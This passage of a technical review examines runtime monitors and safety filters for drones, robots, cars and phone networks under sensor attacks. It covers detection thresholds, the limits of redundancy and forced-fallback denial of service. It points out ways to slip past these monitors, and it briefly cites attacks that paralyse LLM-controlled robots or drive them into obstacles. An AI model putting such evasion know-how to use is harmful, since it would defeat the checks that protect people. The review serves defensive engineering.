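In simulations of a drone, the method distinguished a fault from an attack of this kind and recognised when both occurred at once. It failed when the attacker replayed old measurements while a fault was present. The replayed measurements hid the fault, so the method reported only an attack, and a team that acted on that report would have left the fault in place.

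The method's equations imply that it can confuse faults and attacks in other ways. An attacker whose false data do not fit the model sets off both detectors, which the table would record as both a fault and an attack. Someone who deceives the sensor itself, for example with a false GPS signal, corrupts the measurement before it reaches either detector, so the attack looks like a broken sensor. The method is also harder to apply to vehicles, because the detector at the machine needs to know what the controller has been told to do. The researchers assume that this instruction is zero or follows a fixed pattern, but a delivery robot's instructions change all the time.

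Another approach uses data from outside the control loop. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) match physical measurements from small-scale energy systems against computer logs, which may contain traces of a break-in. They tested this on five cases, one of which involved a false classification. The analysis is only semi-automatic, so it is better suited to an investigation than to an emergency.

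The most urgent decision often does not depend on whether a fault or an attacker caused the problem. A robot that is about to hit someone should brake in either case. The cause matters more for later decisions, such as whether to trust the sensor again, and by then there may be time to examine the logs.

### One monitor or several

A combined monitor can use the same evidence for safety and security checks and keep its responses consistent. Suppose the warehouse robot's lidar readings suddenly jump. A separate security monitor might disconnect the lidar just when the safety monitor needs it to judge the distance to a person. A combined monitor can account for both needs, for example by slowing the robot before disconnecting the lidar.

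Safety and security checks are easiest to combine where all the relevant information passes through one point. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) enforces both kinds of rule on the messages between a drone and its ground station. In a simulated mission with 100 waypoints, the added delay was small in absolute terms but large relative to the messages' normal travel time, partly because the test ran on a single computer, where messages arrived in less than 30 microseconds. Over a real link they typically take 2 to 5 milliseconds, so the same delay would be much less noticeable.

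The case for separate monitors is that one bug or break-in should not disable every protection, and that engineers can verify a small program more thoroughly than a large one. Security checks also change more often than safety checks. Each new version of S3A's primary controller needs a new timing profile, while the rule about when the rod will fall stays the same. If one program contains both, every update changes the program that keeps the machine safe. Mohan and colleagues suggest restricting these updates so that they cannot alter the backup controller or the switching logic.

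How much separation a monitor needs depends on the attacker. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) put their attack detector inside a drone's flight software because their main concern was outsiders who deceive the sensors. They accept that this would not be enough against an intruder in the flight software. The detector would then have to read the sensors directly and be the only component that can command the rotors, an arrangement close to S3A's.

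S3A also suggests a sensible compromise in which separate detectors report to one small decision module. Either detector can trigger the backup controller, and neither can stop the other from doing so. The added security check can therefore only add interventions, so it cannot make the monitor miss a physical danger it would otherwise have caught. Its downside depends largely on how many of the added interventions are false alarms.

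### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these detectors have to decide when a difference between prediction and measurement is large enough to matter. A single odd reading is usually noise, while a smaller error that persists can be a sign of trouble. A *cumulative-sum detector* keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero and changes at every check:

*S*(*t* + 1) = max(0, *S*(*t*) + error − bias)

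The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and measured values. The bias allows for ordinary noise and keeps the total from growing when nothing is wrong. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the bias is 0.2 and the threshold is 1. A steady error of 0.1 leaves the total at zero. If the error rises to 0.5, the total grows by 0.3 at each check and passes the threshold at the fourth, when it reaches 1.2. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces false alarms from brief disturbances, but the same error then takes seven checks to detect. At ten checks a second, this adds a delay of 0.3 seconds. An error that always stays below the bias never causes an alarm at any threshold, which an attacker can exploit.

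Quinonez and colleagues used this detector with a detailed physical model of the vehicle. It detected a false GPS signal on a drone in 0.2 seconds and a falsified camera image on a small car in 0.1 seconds. In one drone test, it detected nearly all of the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An earlier method, which used a simpler model and reset its error total at fixed intervals, had a false-alarm rate of around 40% when it detected nearly as many. The new method changed both the model and the way of adding up errors, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

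In a simulation, a sudden gust pushed the drone away from its predicted motion and set off a false alarm, because the model did not include wind. A wind sensor solved this in the simulation, but it added another component that could fail or that someone could spoof.

Even very low false-alarm rates add up when a monitor checks many times a second. Suppose, again for illustration, that a monitor makes 10 checks a second and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm.

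- There are 36,000 checks an hour, so there are 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one every 2.8 hours.
- If a real attack comes once in 10,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each one.

Even if the detector catches every attack, only about one alarm in 3,601 will be a real attack. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 360 million checks to get down to one false alarm per attack. A warehouse with 50 such robots would have 18 false alarms an hour, and a monitor with several checks of this quality would have correspondingly more.

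The example assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a false alarm at one check does not make another more likely at the next. If they were, an easy remedy would be to require two alarms in a row. The chance of a false pair would be 1 in 10 billion, or about 0.04 false interventions in 10,000 hours. But real checks are rarely independent. A gust of wind lasts much longer than a tenth of a second, and a cumulative-sum detector carries its total from one check to the next, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Clustering causes fewer separate interruptions than the simple count of false alarms, but requiring a second alarm then removes far fewer of them than calculated under independence.

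### What the checks cost in processor time

Security checks also compete with the controller for the processor. A car has about 50 to 60 milliseconds to detect a collision and deploy an airbag, and an industrial robot on a conveyor line has about 50 to 100 milliseconds to respond (Hasan, 2020, *Integrating Security into Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*). A security check that delays either response beyond these limits causes the kind of harm it should help prevent.

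Some machines have plenty of spare processor time. Quinonez and colleagues' detector used about 5.4% of the processor time on their drone and 2.25% on their car. Even with the detector running, the drone's processor was idle roughly 30% of the time.

On busier processors, a common solution is to run security checks only when the control tasks leave time for them. *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Hasan, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose security checks can use spare time on any of its processor cores. The rover detected intrusions 19.05% faster on average than with an earlier scheduling method, with no effect on its control tasks. This approach never delays the control tasks, but a heavily loaded processor may have little or no time left for security.

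Banerjee and Hasan (2026), in *REPOSE*, take the opposite approach and let security work delay the controller occasionally. Many control tasks can miss a few deadlines without danger, so engineers can allow a task at most *m* misses in any *k* consecutive runs. When a detector flags a task as a possible victim of an attack, the scheduler works out which of three actions would fit. If the task normally takes up to *C* milliseconds and clearing the memory that it used takes a fraction *ψ* of that, the actions cost

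- *ψC* to clear the memory,
- *C* to restart the task,
- *C*(1 + *ψ*) to do both.

For a task of 5 milliseconds (an illustrative figure) and the 20% fraction that the researchers use, these come to 1, 5 and 6 milliseconds. The shortest action is not always effective. In a simulated attack on two masses joined by springs, clearing the memory alone left the system in an unsafe state for a long time, because the task had already calculated a wrong result from the false data.

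Banerjee and Hasan tested the scheduling on 5,000 randomly generated sets of ten tasks. They measured overhead by how often the security work failed to fit into the schedule, not by how much processor time it used. With the processor 80% busy, the overhead was 29% if the tasks could not miss any deadlines and 0.06% if they could miss a few. The study assumes that the detector is always right, and when no action fits, the system only alerts an administrator.

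Permitting missed deadlines also requires a larger safety margin. If the warehouse robot's controller runs every tenth of a second and may miss two deadlines in twenty, both misses can come in a row. The margin must then cover the 40 centimetres that the robot travels at full speed on an old command.

Security measures can also interfere with each other. Some defences delay control tasks by random amounts so that an attacker cannot predict when they will run. In an automotive example, *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) limits these delays so that the control cost, a measure of how poorly the controller performs, rises by at most 5%. But S3A depends on regular timing. A monitor that also checks when each task starts would have to accept a wider range of times to allow for the delays, and malware could go undetected if its effects on timing stayed within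 that range. Engineers who wanted both defences would have to supply the monitor with each delay in advance and keep it secret from the attacker.

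## What a monitor can guarantee when its measurements are corrupted

A detector with a well-chosen threshold can reveal that some measurement is wrong, but the monitor's decision on whether the robot may keep driving depends on which one. Under idealised conditions, there is an exact limit to how many sensors an attacker can falsify before the monitor can no longer work out which measurements are wrong.

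Suppose the warehouse robot has three identical distance sensors, and an attacker can falsify one of them. The other two read 5.0 and 5.1 metres, and the falsified one reads 1 metre. A monitor that uses the median gets 5.0 metres. Whatever value the attacker chooses, the median stays within the range of the two unfalsified readings.

Suppose there are only two sensors, and one reads 5 metres while the other reads 1 metre. The person could be at either distance, since each possibility requires exactly one sensor to be false. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second and needs 2.6 metres to stop, so driving on would hit a person 1 metre away, while braking would be unnecessary if the person were 5 metres away. Averaging the readings gives 3 metres, which is wrong in both cases and would let the robot drive on. More accurate sensors would not help, because noise is not causing the disagreement.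 Knowing how often each sensor fails by itself would not help either, because the attacker chooses which one to falsify.

Two sensors are still better than one, because a disagreement between them reveals that something is wrong. If an attacker can falsify up to *q* identical sensors at once, the monitor needs *q* + 1 of them to detect the attack and 2*q* + 1 to find the true distance. Three sensors of the same model may share a weakness, and an attack that works on all of them leaves no majority of correct readings.

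### Sparse observability

Most machines have different kinds of sensors, so the monitor cannot just take the median of their readings. A system is *observable* if its measurements and commands over some period are enough to determine its state. If a robot's state is its position and speed, a position sensor makes it observable, because successive positions give the speed. A speed sensor alone does not, because two robots that start in different places can have the same speeds throughout.

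*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system *k-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any *k* sensors are removed. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi established the basic result for linear systems without noise. In these terms, the state can be reconstructed despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable.

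The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the two-sensor example. Suppose two different states both fit the measurements of all but 2*q* sensors. Only the measurements from those 2*q* sensors can distinguish between the states. If half of them fit one state and half fit the other, either state could be the true one with only *q* false sensors, and no calculation can show which half is false.

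Reconstruction is therefore impossible once an attacker controls half the sensors or more, as Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) point out in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. But the actual limit can be far lower. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle that moves on a flat surface and has eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along each of two axes. Without the two sensors for one position coordinate, the other six cannot determine that coordinate, so the vehicle is not 2-sparse observable. A single false position sensor can therefore leave the monitor with two possible positions, just as in the robot with two distance sensors.

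A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three levels of redundancy. The last column shows what they mean for identical distance sensors, one of which may give a false reading.

| The system stays observable without | States that fit the measurements | Identical sensors |
|---|---|---|
| any 2*q* sensors | only the true one | three |
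| any *q* sensors, but not any 2*q* | a finite number, possibly several | two |
| fewer than *q* sensors | possibly infinitely many | one |

### Why some attacks defeat every monitor

These results concern whether anyone can reconstruct the state. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks what they mean for a monitor that must decide when to switch controllers. The system is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller moves traffic between radio cells, and a verified backup controller takes over if a cell approaches overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can easily acquire.

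The theorem concerns a monitor that leaves the primary controller in charge for as long as the state is inside a *trigger set*, which lies within the recoverable set. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted measurement channels if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable. The main assumptions are that

- the measurements contain no noise, and the switch happens without delay,
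- the attacker falsifies a fixed set of at most *q* channels and can also influence the primary controller,
- the primary controller is able to drive the system into the states that the false measurements would hide.

If the system has enough redundancy, the monitor can reconstruct the true state and the usual argument for runtime assurance applies. Without enough redundancy, two histories of the system can produce exactly the same measurements, even though the state stays inside the trigger set in the first and becomes unsafe in the second. The monitor decides from its measurements alone, so it must make the same decision in both. If it switches, it interrupts a system that was running safely in the first history, and if it doesn't, it allows an accident in the second. Faster computers, better models and more training data make no difference, because the measurements contain no information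 that distinguishes the two histories.

Al-Eryani calls this trade-off a *safety–availability frontier*. The theorem holds only for monitors that wait to switch until the state has left the trigger set, because any monitor can stay safe by switching more often. The redundancy lets a monitor keep the system safe without interrupting it while it is still well inside its limits.

With ordinary random noise, even a very redundant system cannot guarantee safety with certainty, since an extreme error is always possible. The impossibility result still holds with noise, because adding the same noise to two identical sets of measurements does not make them distinguishable. Assuming that the attacker corrupts a fixed set of channels favours the defender. According to Al-Eryani, an attacker who changes channels over time can defeat systems that withstand a fixed attack.

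The last assumption does not always hold, which can help the defender. In a model of six cells arranged in a ring, a primary controller could reach the hidden states with three actuators but not with one or two. Limiting what the primary controller can do might therefore prevent some attacks, although Al-Eryani gives no general rule for when it would. The attacker also needs an accurate model of the system. In simulations, the attack left detectable traces in 92% of cases when the attacker's model had a 1% error, and in 76% when the error was 0.5%. The need for such accuracy makes attacks harder, but designers can hardly base a guarantee on it.

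### Measuring only what safety depends on

A monitor only has to determine whether the system is safe, so some uncertainty about the system's state may be irrelevant. If the warehouse robot's only rule were a speed limit, it would not matter whether the robot was 5 or 50 metres down the aisle.

In the eight-sensor vehicle, one false sensor may leave the monitor unable to determine the position. But the speed has four sources along each axis: two speed sensors, and two position sensors whose successive readings also give the speed. The monitor can still determine the speed if any two of the four drop out. Tan and colleagues could therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle would keep to a speed limit under any attack on a single sensor, but their method gives no such guarantee that it will stay within a marked area.

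Their condition is that whatever the attacker can hide must not affect the safety constraint. They proved that this condition is sufficient for safe control if suitable commands exist. Al-Eryani uses essentially the same condition and proves that it is also necessary for monitors that wait for the safety-relevant output to leave its trigger set.

In the six-cell network, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when checking that every cell stayed below overload. It could tolerate two when the requirement covered only one cell, or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three when it covered only the total load. With a requirement covering three cells, it could still tolerate only one. Across 32 simulated networks of various shapes, the total-load requirement raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate in 78% of cases, and the one-cell requirement raised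 it in 56%. Neither raised it when the cells formed a one-way chain.

Part of this gain comes from weakening the requirement, since the total load can be normal while one cell is overloaded and its neighbour is nearly idle. Narrowing the requirement is sensible if the omitted part has no safety consequences, as Al-Eryani intends. It would be unwise for a warehouse to drop one aisle from its collision rule because the sensors there were easy to falsify.

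### Sensors that the attacker cannot reach

The condition so far allows the attacker to choose any *q* sensors. In practice, designers often know that the attacker cannot tamper with some of them. For example, an attacker who owns a few handsets can falsify handset reports but not a counter inside a base station. If these trusted sensors are enough to determine the state, the monitor can ignore the others, however many of them are false.

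Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels the six-cell network could tolerate with six handset channels and different numbers of trusted counters.

| Trusted counters | If any channel may be false | If only handset channels may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

In one small model of a mobile network, two trusted counters do not determine the state, and knowing that they are trustworthy does not help the monitor, which can still tolerate only two corrupted handset channels. Three trusted counters do determine the state, so the monitor can tolerate corruption in all six handset channels. Further counters add no protection against false handsets. A car or drone would have different thresholds, but the same kind of jump would occur in any system that meets the theorem's assumptions.

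The placement of trusted sensors can matter as much as their number. In the ring, two counters tolerated two corrupted channels when they were in adjacent cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that the opposite could hold in another network, so designers need to calculate the placement for their own system.

The result does not show how to make a sensor trustworthy, which is the difficult part for vehicles. A wheel-speed sensor in a locked housing is harder to reach than a GPS antenna, but it cannot detect people around a robot. Small drones have little room for extra sensors. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), they typically lack the redundancy needed to compare sensors reliably and have to use simple signal checks, which a sophisticated attacker can evade.

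### Why an authentic message can be false

Authenticating a sensor's messages shows who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way, but not that their content is true. In GPS spoofing, for example, an attacker imitates satellite signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. If the receiver then signs that position and sends it to the autopilot, the signature will still be valid. The survey reports that spoofing interfered with a mission of US border-protection drones near the Mexican border.

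Authentication is still useful because it shuts out attackers who can reach only the communication link. This may reduce the number of sensors an attacker can falsify (*q* in the theorem). It does not stop attackers who manipulate what a sensor measures.

Some attacks involve no false measurements. Al-Eryani describes a handset that accurately reports a condition its owner deliberately caused. Similarly, a person in the warehouse could step in front of the robot to stop it. The theorem does not cover such attacks, because the measurements are correct and the backup controller responds to a real situation. In a simulation, the network stayed safe when an attacker added up to two extra sessions per period to one cell, but not when the attacker added five. With five, the monitor still switched correctly, but the backup controller could not move enough traffic away.

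Some measurements are only partly corrupted because a trustworthy computer calculates them from data that an attacker can influence. For example, a base station might correctly average the reports of many handsets, some of which an attacker controls. For these measurements, Al-Eryani limits how far the attacker can shift each value instead of counting false channels. On a scale where 1 means overload, the reference network could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 in every handset measurement at once. A limit on the shift may be more practical for designers to specify, because they can often limit an attacker's influence on an average but cannot rule it out.

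Checking messages against each other has the same weakness as authentication if all the messages depend on data that the attacker controls. Al-Eryani tested a proposed trust score, which rates software agents by how well their reports match the other agents' predictions. When one of five agents was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When false measurements misled all five consistently, each agent's conclusion was correct for the data it received, and no score fell below 0.48 even though the network left its safe range.

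### Acting on every state that fits the data

If the measurements fit several states, a *set-valued monitor* keeps all of them instead of picking one, and switches to the backup controller when any of them is too close to danger. As long as the true state is in the set, the monitor cannot overlook a danger by choosing the wrong state.

*Secure Safety Filter* gives a rule for building the set of possible states when honest measurements contain a limited amount of noise. With *p* sensors, of which up to *q* may be false, a state is possible if it agrees with at least *p* − *q* of them to within the noise limit. Suppose the warehouse robot has three distance sensors, one of which may be false, and honest readings are accurate to within half a metre. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second, so it has to brake if the person could be less than 2.6 metres away.

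1. The sensors read 3.0, 3.4 and 0.8 metres. Only distances from 2.9 to 3.5 metres agree with two sensors. The shortest is 2.9, so the robot continues.
2. If the 3.4-metre sensor is missing, a distance has to agree with only one of the other two. The shortest possible distance is now 0.3 metres, so the robot brakes.
3. If all three sensors are present but the false one reads 2.4 instead of 0.8, it partly agrees with the 3.0-metre reading. The shortest possible distance is then 2.5 metres, and the robot brakes.

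The false reading of 2.4 metres causes a needless stop, but the false reading of 0.8 metres does not, because it is too far from the other readings to be believable. With three sensors, the attacker cannot bring the shortest possible distance below 2.5 metres, the lower limit of the uncorrupted 3.0-metre reading. Noise therefore gives the attacker some influence over a redundant system, but only when the robot is already near the distance that triggers a stop.

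Al-Eryani compared the set-valued monitor with three alternatives in a noise-free simulation of one attack. A load deviation above 1 is unsafe.

| How the monitor decides | Switches to the backup | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one possible state, which the attacker selects | never | 52.9 |
| Switches when the possible states disagree | step 5 | 0.23 |
| Uses the most dangerous possible state | step 13 | 0.58 |
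| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | step 14 | 0.77 |

The set-valued monitor kept the network safe and let the primary controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that switched at the first disagreement. The least-squares monitor, which represents current practice, also kept the network safe and switched even later. However, it has no guarantee, and although it withstood this one attack, it may not withstand others.

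The set-valued monitor needs several past measurements to work out the possible states, so its result is slightly out of date. It then has to calculate how each state has developed since. When Al-Eryani left out this calculation, the network became unsafe at step 16, but the monitor did not switch until step 18.

With noise, the cost of this caution depends on how clearly the measurements reveal a dangerous difference between two states. Al-Eryani describes this with a margin *γ*, which is small if the difference barely shows after the removal of the 2*q* most informative channels. If the total noise over the measurement period is at most *v*, the monitor avoids needless switches under any permitted attack exactly when

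*γ* ≥ 2*v*/(*τ* − *τ*₀)

Here *τ*₀ is the largest deviation at which the primary controller should still be in charge, and *τ* is the deviation at which the monitor switches. In the reference network, *γ* is 0.913, *τ*₀ is 0.2 and *τ* is 0.3. With *v* = 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.6 and the condition holds. With *v* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2, so the condition fails and the monitor may switch needlessly. The monitor remains safe in both cases. Raising *τ* would make needless switches less likely but would move the trigger boundary closer to the edge of the recoverable set.

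The margin also explains why the number of tolerable false sensors can be misleading on its own. Al-Eryani refitted the network model to 400 samples of its own output, which introduced an error of about 0.14%. An exact test then gave the number as three instead of one, although the margin had hardly changed. The error had made some hidden states visible in theory, but so faintly that any real noise would conceal them. Designers who quote such a number should therefore also give the smallest margin they accepted.

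The monitor protects safety better than availability. If the sensors cannot determine the true state, an attacker can trigger the fallback with false readings alone. For example, a false reading of 1 metre stops a robot whose path is clear for 5 metres. With enough redundancy, the attacker has to bring the system itself to the trigger boundary, for example by influencing the primary controller. Switching is then correct, but the attacker still controls when it happens. No monitor that relies on these sensors can prevent such switches without giving up safety.

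### Safety filters for drones and vehicles under attack

Several recent safety filters apply the same idea to moving machines. They allow only commands that are safe in every state the machine could be in. Their guarantees depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook when the tests succeed.

In the 2024 simulation of the eight-sensor vehicle, Tan and colleagues falsified the readings from three of the sensors. Four states fitted the measurements, and the filter could not determine which was real. It still kept the vehicle inside the permitted area, mostly with small changes to the original commands. It could do so because a single command could be safe for all four states. The filter also had to start with a few measurements for which every possible state was safe.

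The drone in *Secure Safety Filter* also had eight measurements. In real flights, it had to stay inside a square 6 metres wide while one measurement was false. The ordinary safety filter failed under three of the four kinds of attack, one more than in the simulations. The secure filter again brought the drone back each time. In one case, though, the drone then flew more cautiously near one side.

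The flights were a limited test of the assumptions. The two sets of measurements were exact copies of one estimate, and the researchers altered one copy in software. Independent sensors would have disagreed slightly even without an attack, and the researchers plan to test them later. The guarantee also covers only one false measurement out of eight, but a spoofed GPS signal could falsify four, by changing both position coordinates and both speeds in one set. The flight controller that stabilised the drone kept its own correct estimate, so the tests do not show what would happen if an attack corrupted that estimate too.

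*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to machines with more complicated motion and tests it on a simulated vehicle that steers like a unicycle. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. As in Al-Eryani's theorem, however, the attacker can falsify only a limited number of sensors and cannot switch to others later.

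Finding all the possible states can also take too long. A simple method checks every combination of sensors that could be uncorrupted. With eight sensors, three of them corrupted, there are 56 combinations, but with thirty sensors, ten of them corrupted, there are about 30 million. The filter in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* avoids most of this work by calculating a conservative limit on the command directly. It is faster, but it may change commands that were already safe, which can reduce performance.

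A learned primary controller does not necessarily make the set harder to find. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that a central supervisor can work out which histories are possible from the measurements and the commands carried out, without knowing how the controller chose them. This generally fails when several controllers act separately and none has all the measurements and commands, so a fleet of robots that coordinate without a central computer would need a different method.

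All the filters by Tan and colleagues also assume that a suitable command exists at every step, which is not certain. If the drone could be near either the left or the right edge of the permitted area, a command that is safe in one position may be dangerous in the other. The researchers say that this condition is hard to verify in general, and that under some attacks no command can rule out a safety violation. In their drone tests, the fallback when no suitable command existed was to stop moving. This is reasonable inside a fenced area, but an attacker who can make the sensors disagree too much can then keep the drone from finishing its flight.

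## How an adversary can use the fallback to deny service

A drone may be designed to stop when it has no provably safe command. If an adversary provokes the stop on purpose, it is a *forced fallback*, and the drone becomes unavailable to its owner even though its safety function works correctly.

This makes the attack easy to overlook. If someone steps into the aisle each time the warehouse robot sets off, the robot's log contains a series of correct interventions, and an engineer searching it for a fault would find none.

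### How a forced fallback differs from other attacks

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a computer with so much work or traffic that it can no longer respond. An adversary can also deny service by forcing a fallback, which doesn't require a flood and which a faster computer wouldn't prevent. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes robots that have all the computing power they need but stop because an input looks like a legitimate alert.

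This kind of denial of service also differs from a software crash. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the program keeps running and produces valid output, and only the driving decision is wrong. Test tools that look for crashes and corrupted memory will therefore miss it.

Other attackers try to make a machine move dangerously. Steinberg and Gal cite earlier work in which attackers made robots accelerate towards obstacles, with a success rate close to 100%. A runtime monitor is a sensible defence against this because it can override the dangerous command, but it doesn't help against a forced fallback, where the attacker wants the override to happen.

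Different attacks can make a robot stand still, so the stillness alone does not identify the attack. FreezeVLA, another attack that Steinberg and Gal cite, paralyses robots 76.2% of the time with specially computed images that make the robot's model end its output early. The robot then stops because its model has failed, rather than because an attacker has forced the fallback.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

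A robot that a prankster has stopped in an aisle is unavailable but still safe, whereas a car stopped on a road can also be unsafe. Wan and colleagues warn that a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, particularly on a motorway exit ramp. A car that stays where it stopped may force others into the oncoming lane or block fire engines from leaving their station. In simulations reported in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the open-source driving system Apollo sometimes stopped partway through a lane change and blocked a vehicle approaching in the other lane.

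Many monitors treat a stopped ground vehicle as safe indefinitely, without accounting for other traffic. An attacker can trigger a stop where it does the most harm, and do so again the next day.

### PlanFuzz: how Wan and colleagues looked for excessive caution

Wan and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make a self-driving car give up a normal manoeuvre just by adding harmless-looking objects or road users nearby. They studied the planning software, which decides when to drive on, stop or change lanes. This software is part of the primary controller rather than a separate monitor, but it makes the same kind of judgement, and the stop that follows is the same kind of fallback.

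They first had to define "too cautious". A collision is easy to recognise in a test, but a stop may be perfectly right. Their requirement was

safe to drive → do not stop

No program can measure "safe to drive" directly, so they replaced it with conditions that it can check. They called each resulting rule a *planning invariant*. It consists of

- a driving situation, such as following a lane,
- conditions on everything around the car, for example that all stationary objects are outside the lane,
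- the expected behaviour, in this case that the car keeps going.

The conditions come from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. If everything around the car meets them and the software still stops or abandons the manoeuvre, the decision counts as overly cautious.

Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for such decisions automatically:

1. It generates objects and road users and adjusts them until they meet the conditions.
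2. It runs the planning software and measures how close the program came to the part of the code that stops the car.
3. It keeps the cases that came closest, alters them and tries again.

PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so a perception error cannot explain the result. The tool needs the source code, which suits its purpose of helping developers find flaws before attackers do. It took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw from starting points known to lead to one. A general-purpose testing tool found none from the same starting points in 24 hours.

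### The nine flaws

The researchers tested three open-source planners, from Baidu's Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and from Autoware.AI 1.14, and found nine distinct flaws.

| Driving situation | Software | Flaws | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | 1 | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | 2 | One permanent stop, one emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | 1 | Car stays in its lane and may never arrive |
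| Passing a blockage by using another lane | Apollo | 2 | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | 2 | One permanent stop, one emergency stop that can become permanent |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | 1 | Permanent stop |

Eight of the nine flaws could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. Every Apollo flaw was present in both versions.

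Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws by running the complete driving software in a simulator, more than ten times for each flaw. In one case they left the simulation running for about 30 minutes after the car had stopped. The car did not move again, and they confirmed from the code that it never would.

The researchers also tested one Autoware flaw with data from a real car. For safety, a person drove the car while its sensors recorded the surroundings. They then gave the recording to the planner, which decided to stop in every frame. The flaw therefore does not depend on a simulator's clean data, although the software never controlled the real car.

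### Why fixed margins cause needless stops

Wan and colleagues attribute three flaws to fixed safety buffers and five to overly cautious judgements about what other road users intend to do. The ninth is probably a programming error. Several of the judgements about intentions also partly depend on fixed distances. At a junction with stop signs, for example, Apollo used a distance threshold to determine which road users it had to wait for, and these could include some that were never going to move.

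The buffers work by subtraction. To check whether a vehicle fits between the objects on either side of it, the planner calculates

usable width = gap between the objects − 2 × buffer

and treats the way as blocked if the result is less than the vehicle's width. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the warehouse robot is 0.8 metres wide, the gap is 1.2 metres and the buffer is 0.3 metres. The usable width is then 0.6 metres, so the robot stops, although it would fit through with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. If nobody moves the objects, it stays there.

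A smaller buffer could prevent the attack, but it could also cause collisions, because the existing value may be the one that engineers found necessary for safety. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the speed instead, since a slow vehicle needs less room. If 0.15 metres were enough at a crawl, the robot would have a usable width of 0.9 metres and could creep through. An attacker could still slow it down but could no longer stop it this way. The researchers did not build such a planner, and they warn that it would have to account for many other factors, such as vehicle size and road conditions.

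They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. Such a detector would be prone to false alarms, because almost everything people leave beside a road is there for innocent reasons.

### What later versions and studies added

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all these flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. Studies of Apollo 7.0 found that needless stops continued, but did not establish whether the same flaws remained.

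In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0 with one other vehicle and no attacker. They found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 causes. By their classification, five of the causes, accounting for 156 of the 520 behaviours, left the car standing still.

One of them occurred at stop signs. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and at a stop sign only the stop-sign routine can remove that wall. If the software recalculated the route after the front of the car had crossed the line, it no longer selected this routine, so the wall stayed in place and the car remained stopped. In another case, the car could not reach its destination because two lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and a fixed rule allowed at most 3.80.

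The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared with no apparent side effects. At least some needless stops are therefore mistakes that engineers can correct without giving up safety.

Perception errors can also cause needless stops. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged ordinary roadside objects in a simulator, following public guidelines for their placement. Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws they tested, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. Sometimes it waited for an object it had mistaken for a pedestrian. PlanFuzz excluded such errors, and better margins would not prevent them. In one scenario the software mistook a red light for green, so an attacker who aims only to stop a car this way could end up causing a crash.

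*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open autopilots in situations where the car had to decide whether to go ahead of another vehicle or wait. All eight sometimes went when they should have waited. At one kind of junction, one autopilot's failure rate reached 71.5%. Excessive caution is therefore not the main weakness of self-driving software in general.

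Only Apollo showed what the researchers call irrational overcaution. When merging at a yield sign, it waited in 12.7% of cases although it could safely have gone. It also had the lowest rate of unsafe decisions in that situation, 0.8%, compared with 2.5% to 31.5% for the others. These results seem to fit the familiar trade-off between safety and performance, but at intersections with yield signs Apollo made an unsafe decision in 55.4% of cases.

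Li and colleagues conclude that an autopilot that passes a safety test is not necessarily correct, because it can pass by stopping unnecessarily. If a test programme counted only collisions, an autopilot would score well for the kind of caution that PlanFuzz exploits.

### False warnings to robots controlled by language models

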